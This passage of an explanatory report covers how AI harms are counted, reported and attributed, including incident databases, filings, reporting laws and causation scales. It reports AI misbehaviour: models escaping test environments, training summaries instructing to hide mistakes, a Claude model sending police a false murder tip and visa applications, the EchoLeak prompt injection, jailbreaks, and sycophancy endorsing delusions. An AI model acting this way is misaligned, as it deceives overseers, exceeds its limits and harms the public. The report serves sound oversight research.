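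A fair benchmark is therefore probably nearer 0.4 than 1, but 0.123 is still well below it. This matters for a common defence of incomplete data. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same cancels out when one period is compared with another. That is true as arithmetic: if a database catches 5% of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is right. The California comparison suggests that the share caught is not steady, even for self-driving cars, which get a lot of press attention. Without separate evidence that the share has held steady, a rise in database entries is weak evidence of a rise in harm. (Neither series says much about safety until someone divides by the miles driven.)

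### Looking for incidents in company filings

Companies' reports to investors might fill some of the gaps. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file annual and quarterly reports, plus notices of major events, and leaving out something important can be illegal.

Chincholikar and Chawla checked how many known incidents appear in company filings. They started with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026 and tried to identify the company behind each one. They excluded most of them because the company was private or foreign, they could not identify it with confidence, or the source named only an individual or a general type of actor. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, more than half of them at Alphabet and Meta. For each incident, they searched the company's filings from the 12 months after it.

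| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Seven of the 307 incidents (2.3%) were therefore identifiable. A second coder disagreed about all three legal cases, and depending on how those disagreements are settled, the number could be as low as five. The search itself seems to have been sound. The researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed disclosures.

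The seven cases mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its business of buying houses at prices set by an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

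Companies have to tell investors about what is financially important, and a chatbot's bad advice to one user rarely is, so this is not evidence that they broke the law. Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. That helps explain why Allmendinger and colleagues, who gave companies credit for naming the right type of risk, found much more disclosure than Chincholikar and Chawla did.

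The study began with incidents that had reached the press, so it can't be used to estimate how many incidents companies knew about that never did. Filings are a poor place for an evaluator to discover cases, but they are worth checking once a case is known because they occasionally include a dollar figure for the damage.

### What public records are good for

Public records are most useful for finding out which kinds of harm occur. One well-documented case is enough to show that an AI note-taker can put a false claim of drug use into a medical record, or that a police officer can use a licence-plate reader on his wife. A developer's list of risks is incomplete if it omits a harm that has already happened, regardless of how often it happens. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy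 and cyberattacks, which can serve as a checklist. The paper also tracks each theme's share of coverage over time, but those shares measure press attention and are a poor guide to which harms are growing.

Reading incident reports can reveal more than counting them. When Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving entries themselves, they could identify the first Waymo incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival there in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This wasn't a blind test, since they had already analysed California's data. But the articles included information about who was operating where, which the monthly totals left out.

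The other use is to set a lower bound, because the true number of harms cannot be smaller than the number of genuine cases on record. Suppose a developer's prediction implies an average of one serious injury a year, and the evaluator finds five in one year. If the prediction were right, five or more injuries would occur in only about 0.4% of years, so the evaluator can reject it without knowing how many other injuries went unrecorded. Finding no injuries would not confirm the prediction.

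A lower bound has to be built from cases that would hold up if disputed. This requires removing duplicates, near misses, safety tests and articles about a general pattern, and deciding how to treat untested allegations. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues' software gave a figure of at least 10,014 harms, but this can't serve as a lower bound because it rests almost entirely on estimates from composite reports. The three individual cases left in the OECD's results involved four people harmed. Four is a much safer minimum, but so low that hardly any prediction would conflict with it.

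## Getting reports from developers, users and victims

Somebody usually knows about a harm even when no journalist does. The developer may have the conversation in its logs, the clinic may have corrected the note, and the patient knows what happened at her appointment. A reporting system lets these people tell someone who keeps count. It can raise the reporting probability well above what news coverage achieves and make that probability easier to estimate, because an evaluator who knows who had to report which incidents has some idea of what is missing.

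Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The designers of such a system have to choose:

- whether its goal is learning or holding someone accountable;
- who reports, and to whom;
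- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights;
- whether a hazard or near miss is enough, or only actual harm counts;
- whether the law compels anyone to report;
- who learns the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with a report, such as publishing it, auditing the company or imposing a penalty.

A reporting system's goal constrains most of the other choices about its design. People will not report their own mistakes to an agency that fines people for them, so Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability. They suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems.

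### Who reports, and to whom

Aviation shows how complete reporting can be. The longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025), cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US are reported to the regulator. An evaluator with 1,000 reports can therefore estimate that about 1,100 collisions occurred, but nobody has a comparable reporting rate for AI incidents.

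Most of the wildlife reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed. Duplicates complicate the total, but they show how often one source picks up an incident that another has reported.

AI harms may be more like pesticide harms, which reach people far from the farm. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and several government agencies collect or share reports of pesticide incidents, because none of them has all the information. If an AI note-taker writes a false note about a patient, the patient knows it is false, the clinic knows which product it uses, and perhaps only the vendor knows which model was running that day.

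The number of reports also depends on who receives them. A regulator can order a fix, but it may be reluctant to invite reports that make its own work look bad. An agency with no power to punish, such as NASA in aviation, wins trust more easily.

Gailmard and colleagues propose sending AI incident reports through existing channels where there are any, so that a failure in a medical device goes to the Food and Drug Administration. This saves companies from filing twice, but an evaluator then has to merge many archives. US cybersecurity reporting is already scattered in this way, and Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. Participants at a US government workshop in May 2026 asked for common reporting formats for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

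### Compulsory or voluntary

Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Several of the 11 existing systems they looked at already combine the two. The FDA, for example, requires reports from manufacturers and accepts them from doctors and patients. They recommend starting with a narrow duty because a broad one floods the agency with trivial reports, which makes the serious ones harder to spot.

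What companies must report under a narrow duty depends heavily on its wording. Some US states exempted stolen data from their breach-reporting laws if it was encrypted, so companies left out breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) that found that consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that changed their laws to cover these cases. An evaluator comparing company reports before and after such a change could easily mistake better reporting for more breaches.

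Voluntary systems can also collect many reports. NASA's aviation system has received more than two million. But the total depends on how willing people are to report, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often incidents happen. The approach also does not always work in other industries. When the US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

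Compulsory reports can support a count if companies comply and the definition stays the same, while voluntary reports are better for discovering kinds of harm that nobody thought to put in the definition.

### Candid reports and lawsuits

A candid report helps other companies avoid the same failure, but victims' lawyers and prosecutors can also use it against the company that wrote it. If a developer discovers that an update made its chatbot encourage self-harm, for example, its engineers will want to write down exactly what went wrong, but its lawyers may well advise against it.

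There is decent evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses reports. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though they might not actually do so. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, in which case an evaluator loses the report and, often, the logs needed to establish the cause.

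NASA's system deals with the problem by removing names and, with some exceptions, keeping the reports out of the regulator's enforcement cases. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a similar *safe harbour* for AI, which would protect a company from penalties if it reported promptly and fully and was not wilfully negligent.

One argument for a reporting duty with consequences is that someone who was refused a loan or misdiagnosed may not know that an AI system was involved, and a confidential report to an agency won't tell them. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. Accountability may also prevent harm directly. Kesari found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because it made careless firms more careful.

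Confidentiality may also achieve less in AI than in aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A close working relationship between regulator and industry has served aviation well, but in AI it might lead to the industry controlling its regulator.

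One compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. US patient-safety law does roughly this by making a hospital's analysis for a patient safety organisation privileged, but not the patient's medical record. Companies could go further and publish the numbers an evaluator mainly needs to estimate harm: how many cases there were, when they happened, how bad they were and how much people used the system. They could keep their account of the causes confidential. Plaintiffs would still learn something from the numbers, so companies would probably resist even this.

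Anonymity also makes reports harder to evaluate. If two reports lack names, places and exact dates, evaluators may be unable to tell whether they describe the same event. Evaluators may also be unable to see the full reports. All 11 systems in Gailmard and colleagues' review give the public some access, but a few release only summaries or anonymised reports. In 2024, MITRE, a US research organisation, launched a scheme for AI incidents that shares anonymised data only within a group of trusted contributors.

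### Near misses

Most safety reports describe events that harmed nobody. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If an AI reporting system had the same mix, 1,000 reports would include about 180 cases of harm, and counting every report as a harm would overstate the total more than fivefold.

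There is no standard ratio for converting near misses into harms. In another estimate cited by Wei and Heim, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The ratio depends on which incidents people report and how hard anyone looks for them.

*Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (Anews, September 2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models did something questionable, such as escaping a restricted test environment. Unnamed sources told Axios that most had caused no known harm and many were not yet public. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. This total mixes attempts with successes and tests with real use, so it can't go into a harm estimate as it stands.

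Near misses are still worth collecting because they reveal ways a system can fail before anyone is hurt. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. (The later section on updating a prediction covers how near misses bear on the chance of a rare disaster.) Near-miss reports are much more useful when they include the number of cases checked, so that readers can calculate a rate. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report on six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, gives an example of such rates. Models working on long tasks write summaries for themselves, and some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI found this behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. These rates measure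 misbehaviour in training rather than harm, but they can be compared. OpenAI warned against using the individual cases it described to measure frequency.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China's rule concerns illegal content, which overlaps only partly with harm. New York has since adopted such a duty, and US federal agencies have issued voluntary practices. The table shows the main Western rules.

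| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish the reports |
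| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary, starting January 1, 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | Annual report by a new state office; the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
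| US federal practices of October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, voluntarily | A "control incident" or near miss | None binding | Details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

**The European Union.** The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
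- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 does not require providers to report near misses. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the deadlines in the table. It may file an incomplete report first and complete it later.

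In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its start date of August 2, 2026 does not seem to have changed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems were postponed, so it will probably produce few reports before December 2027. Even then, most injuries involving AI medical devices will go through the separate reporting system for devices, because for those products Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights rules.

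Article 55, which covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, was not part of the delay and has applied since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers defines "without undue delay" as two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

**California and New York.** SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

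- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to injury or death;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to injury or death;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which generally means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- a model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

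The last item does not require harm, so the law covers one kind of near miss. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept them from the public. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline.

**The US federal government.** On October 16, 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definitions. A *control incident* occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. (The official term is "SI control incident", because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident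 Response Practices* explains, an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

The word "uninstructed" excludes many incidents. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies regard the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. Ordinary misuse, such as a fraudster cloning a voice, is excluded for the same reason.

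The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies are asked to send details of control incidents and near misses to units within NIST and the National Security Agency. It is unclear how voluntary this is. A week earlier, a Federal Trade Commission spokesman had said that disclosure was "not optional". The White House's AI task force also called it a duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios, reports no mention of how anyone would check compliance or what the penalties would be. A bill in Congress would create a firmer duty by giving developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

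Even with full compliance with these rules, most of the 60 invented cases from the earlier question, in which 13- to 17-year-olds receive hospital treatment for self-harm that an AI companion encouraged, would probably go unreported. Article 73 would generally not apply, because companions are not on the list of high-risk uses. Article 55 might apply if the companion runs on one of the largest models and that model's developer hears about the case, but any report might never become public. One teenager's injury is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and the developer has not lost control of the model in the sense the law seems to intend. The federal practices concern agents in training and testing.

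From July 1, 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. These reports will count conversations in which the company noticed a risk, not injuries. They could help estimate exposure, although a company that got better at noticing risks would appear to have more users in crisis.

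### When it happened, when someone noticed, when they told anyone

Nearly all of these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, which can be long after the event. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company was running an automated test in which it had told the model to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. One page had a police tip form, where the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

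*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) dates the discovery to September 28. The other dates come from police and federal statements in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police*.

| What happened | Date in 2026 | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|
| The model sent the tip | July 18 | 0 |
| Anthropic found it | September 28 | 72 |
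| Anthropic told the police | Week of October 5 | About 80 |
| Anthropic told the federal task force and the public | October 9 | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and nearly all of that delay was in detecting it. If a law had required Anthropic to report within 24 hours of discovery, the police would still have waited 73 days. Such a deadline can also put a company that searches its old logs thoroughly at a disadvantage to one that never looks, because each discovery creates a new deadline to meet. The police had the tip all along, but a filter had marked it as spam, and they had no obvious way of knowing that an AI model wrote it.

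No investigator acted on the tip, so the incident is best described as a near miss. None of the binding laws in the table seems to cover it, because nobody was hurt and California's rule on deception is about a model deceiving its developer, not the police. The federal practices, published a week after the disclosure, do list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident. It is debatable whether this message was "uninstructed", because the model had been told to make up tasks and nobody had forbidden it to use forms.

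The time it takes to detect an incident varies a lot. OpenAI found one of the incidents in the Mediafax report after ten days and another after 22. Searches of old logs tend to turn up several incidents at once. According to UA.News, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. These applications would look like a burst in the autumn if they were counted by date of disclosure.

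An evaluator who knows the usual delays from older cases can correct for the undercount in recent months:

**estimated eventual reports = reports so far / share of reports that normally arrive by this time**

Suppose that, in some invented system, 20% of reports arrive within one month of the event, 50% within three months and 80% within six. At the end of December, the records look like this:

| Month of the event | Time elapsed | Reports so far | Share normally in by now | Estimated eventual reports |
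|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 6 months | 24 | 80% | 30 |
| September | 3 months | 15 | 50% | 30 |
| November | 1 month | 6 | 20% | 30 |

Correcting for reporting delays completely removes the three-quarters fall in the raw incident counts between June and November. The corrected November figure is very uncertain, since two more or two fewer reports would move the estimate by ten. The method also assumes that delays have stayed the same, but a new reporting law or better monitoring would change them. And because it only estimates how many reports will eventually arrive, it leaves out harms that nobody ever reports.

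### Patterns in many users' reports

Most everyday harms that affect one person at a time aren't counted under the laws, and a single person's report often proves little. A doctor who finds a mistake in an AI-written note can't tell whether it is a fluke, but if doctors in several clinics find the same mistake, something is probably wrong with the product.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes schemes in which people affected by one particular AI system report their bad experiences with it. Whoever runs the scheme looks for patterns as reports accumulate, and acts when a pattern meets some condition. By contrast, the AI Incident Database collects separate news events about any AI system, and a *bug bounty* pays people for finding flaws and usually handles each flaw separately.

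One of their examples is a hospital that collects reports about an AI note-taker and notices repeated errors in visits about pregnancy complications. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these visits make up 2% of all visits and the hospital receives 100 error reports a month. If errors and reporting were spread evenly, about two reports would concern these visits, but the hospital gets eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more only about 0.1% of the time, so the excess deserves an investigation even though no single report looks unusual.

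This excess could mislead in two ways. If the hospital checks 50 kinds of visit every month, it has about a 5% chance of finding at least one excess this large by luck. The maternity staff might also be four times as likely as everyone else to report an error. Dai and colleagues list differences in who reports, and why, among the open research questions. Checking a random sample of notes from both groups would show whether maternity notes contain more errors, because it doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report.

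The model for this kind of scheme is VAERS, the US system for vaccine side effects, which accepts reports from anyone. Its staff look for side effects that are reported more often than expected for a particular vaccine. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors described individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

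Users have already reported problems with AI informally. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic, agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. So many people posted examples on Twitter that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine articles, but had not led to comparable action when Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2025. The problem was harder to fix, since some cases had begun before the update. Dai and colleagues also suspect that long personal stories are less effective than thousands of similar screenshots at showing that a fault is widespread.

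An organisation that collects complaints also needs someone to analyse them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing them as a whole.

Who runs the scheme affects what an evaluator can learn from it. A developer can match reports to model updates and usage data and fix the fault, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. An outside group has more freedom to publish and can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it usually sees only the reports people send in and lacks the usage data needed to calculate an incident rate. The laws in the table do not generally require companies to publish that data with their incident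 reports.

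## Deciding whether the AI system caused the harm

When a teenager dies by suicide after months of using a chatbot, the chatbot may have had nothing to do with the death, or it may have been the deciding influence. Before counting such a case, the evaluator has to decide which is more likely and what evidence to base that judgment on.

### Four meanings of "the AI caused it"

News reports and lawsuits often move between four claims as if they were the same:

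| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An AI system was present | Account records, logs or a device showing that someone used it |
| It contributed to the harm | A record of what the system did, in the right order, and a believable route from that to the harm |
| The harm would not have happened without it | Some way to judge what would have happened otherwise, such as rerunning the software or looking at similar people who didn't use it |
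| It raises the harm rate in a population | Harm rates in comparable groups with and without the system |

A record that mentions an AI system may not show that the system caused harm, or even that the person used it. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records for terms such as "ChatGPT", which found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. In 28 of them, the delusions were about AI, but nothing in the notes showed that the patient had talked to an AI system. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The raters judged that the remaining 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning roughly that a chatbot had helped to bring on or worsen their delusions. Counting all 73 patients would have given 2.6 times as many cases.

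An AI system can also contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice might have got the money with a text message instead. And a system can cause individual harms without raising the overall rate of harm, if it prevents as many as it causes.

What the evaluator needs to show about causation depends on what was predicted. If a developer predicted how many extra injuries its product would cause, a count that includes injuries the product merely contributed to will probably be too high.

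### Investigating an agent

The easiest cases to investigate are often those involving *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a bank account. Software can log everything an agent does, and investigators can sometimes run it again. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It treats an incident as a chain of causes of three types:

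- *System factors* are the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools).
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious text.
- *Cognitive errors* are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

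When Anthropic's model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police, the contextual factors were a web page with a tip form and instructions that didn't rule out submitting it. The obvious system factor to check is whether any scaffolding should have blocked outgoing messages. The cognitive error may have been that the model failed to recognise that the form was real, or that it recognised this and submitted the tip anyway. These possibilities call for different fixes, and we can't tell from the outcome alone which one occurred.

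To tell them apart, investigators need a good deal of information:

- timestamped inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, including the model's written reasoning;
- the exact version of the model and of the system around it, with a log of recent changes;
- settings such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the output) and the random seed;
- what each tool allowed the agent to do, what state it was in before and after, and any errors.

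Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the AI system's version, its non-sensitive settings and redacted logs. Developers would keep the rest for investigators who ask.

Public information about an incident rarely shows why an AI system acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot's filters had clearly missed the email, but it was unclear whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might help settle this, although Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

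Logs are also deleted over time. In May 2025 Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. If a customer's incident took as long to surface as the police tip (72 days), the logs could already be gone.

If the logs and the model version survive, investigators can test directly whether the harm would have happened without some factor. Suppose they rerun an incident like the police tip 200 times and the model sends a false tip in 40 runs. They add one line forbidding it to submit forms, and the number falls to two. The missing line then accounts for about 38 of the 40 tips, or 95%. (Because the model's output is partly random, this is still a probability for the original incident. The test also assumes that the web pages haven't changed.)

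### Scales for drug side effects

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a person if they hadn't used the chatbot. Drug regulators have a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a pill, so they grade each case by how likely it is that the drug caused the illness.

One widely used scale comes from UMC, the Swedish centre that works with the World Health Organization on drug safety. Its main grades are as follows:

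| WHO-UMC grade | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug explains the event; a plausible response when the patient stops the drug; a specific, recognised kind of reaction; if necessary, the reaction returns when the patient restarts |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes are unlikely; a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could also explain the event |
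| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other causes are plausible |

Two more labels cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

The Naranjo scale of 1981 instead gives points for answers to a set of questions, with zero for "don't know". A total of nine or more means "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful". *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), which has language models apply the scale to case reports, reproduces most of its questions.

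| Naranjo question | Yes | No | Use for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | Works, once such reports exist |
| Did the event follow exposure? | +2 | −1 | Weak, because people use chatbots for months or years |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | Fails after a death; otherwise hard to separate from treatment |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 | −1 | Fails after a death; unethical to test deliberately |
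| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Works, but the answer is nearly always yes |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Fails, because there is no accepted placebo chatbot |
| Did blood tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | Fails |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | Weak, because distress can also increase use |
| Did the patient react similarly before? | +1 | 0 | Works, if earlier logs exist |
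| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Works for the event, but not for its cause |

The questions about stopping, restarting, the placebo and the blood test can't be answered for a suicide. Even if every other answer pointed to the chatbot, the total would be eight, which is too low for "definite". On the WHO-UMC scale, neither a suicide nor a delusion is specific enough to chatbots to qualify as "certain", and most cases would probably be rated "possible".

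The question about timing assumes that both the exposure and the harm have a clear start. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. If someone used ChatGPT for two years before falling ill, the timing is very weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the illness.

The questions about stopping and restarting can mislead even when the patient lives. In *You're Not Crazy*, psychiatrists describe a 26-year-old woman who twice developed delusions during intense use of ChatGPT. The second episode looks like a reaction returning on re-exposure, but she had also slept too little before both. Danish psychiatrists had a patient in his twenties whose symptoms eased in hospital even though he kept messaging ChatGPT. Under the scales' criteria, this is evidence against the chatbot being the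 cause. Yet he had no history of mental illness, and in the chat log ChatGPT repeatedly endorsed his belief that he belonged to a secret resistance movement. His psychiatrists concluded that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, but acknowledged that they couldn't know what would have happened.

I think the most serious problem is the question about other causes.

A history of depression moves that answer from +2 to −1, enough to turn a "probable" case into a "possible" one. But people with depression may be the users a chatbot affects most. *Dispositions and Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Anjum, Chandler and Rocca, 2022) proposes assessing the drug, the patient's vulnerability and the interaction between them, so that vulnerability becomes part of the explanation. This approach seems to suit chatbots better. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez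 and colleagues, 2026) suggests such an interaction between a vulnerable user and a chatbot that flatters and makes things up. An evaluator could check whether the model tends to endorse delusions, whether the user was vulnerable, and whether the log shows one reinforcing the other.

UMC warns that no grading system of this kind precisely estimates how likely a causal link is or measures how much a drug contributed. An evaluator should therefore report the number of cases at each grade, and shouldn't treat "possible" as, say, a 30% chance. UMC's page *Clinical assessment* explains that it usually wants more than one case before it suspects a drug. It then judges the cases together using the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 checklist that includes the strength and consistency of the association.

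### Whose decision it was

Attribution also covers who made the decisions that led to the harm. The *developer* builds the AI system, the *deployer* puts it to work, and the *user* operates it, although one company can fill more than one role. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET report, sorts cases from the AI Incident Database into six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Example | Whose decisions stand out |
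|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Developer and user |
| Misuse | Forum users imitating celebrities with ElevenLabs' voice software | User |
| Attack on the AI system | Prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards | Attacker |
| AI failure | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of recipients | Developer, and the agency that missed the error |
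| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers who accepted a faulty cheating detector's results | Deployer and its reviewers |
| Integration harm | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours | Deployer |

Several mechanisms can contribute to the same harm. The cheating detector was voice-recognition software that the testing organisation ETS used on an English test for immigrants to the UK. It flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. Many people would have kept their visas if the software had been more accurate, the reviewers had caught its errors, or officials had not relied on the result.

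Labelling an incident "user error" can obscure a developer's decision that contributed to it. Drivers are supposed to supervise driver-assistance software, but the US road safety regulator found many crashes in which the software handed back control less than a second before impact.

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failure. Another 48 were either harm by design or misuse, but outsiders couldn't tell which because they didn't know what model the perpetrators had used. In borderline cases, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional, which probably makes unintentional harm look somewhat more common than it is.

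These distinctions matter when testing a prediction. A wave of voice-cloning fraud is relevant to a developer's forecast of misuse, but it doesn't contradict a forecast of how often the developer's model makes mistakes.

### When several agents interact

When a system combines several models, Ezell and colleagues ask for the logs of all of them. If the agents belong to different companies, someone also has to match those logs by time and transaction.

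Dividing the blame between two agents is harder still. Suppose a supplier's agent quotes a wrong price, a retailer's agent accepts it without checking, and the retailer loses money. The loss occurs in 20% of reruns, and correcting either agent cuts that to 1%. By the calculation used for the missing instruction, each agent accounts for 95% of the losses, which adds up to 190%. The total can exceed 100% because the loss needed both faults, so fixing either one prevents it.

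If two agents independently leak the same file, fixing only one doesn't prevent the leak, so each appears to account for 0% of the harm. Investigators therefore need to test the effect of fixing both agents together as well as each one separately. The evaluator should count the event once and not expect the shares to sum to 100%.

When drugs interact, UMC advises assessing the drug that altered the other's effect. AI agents can influence each other, so there may be no single agent to assess.

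### The chatbot death lawsuits

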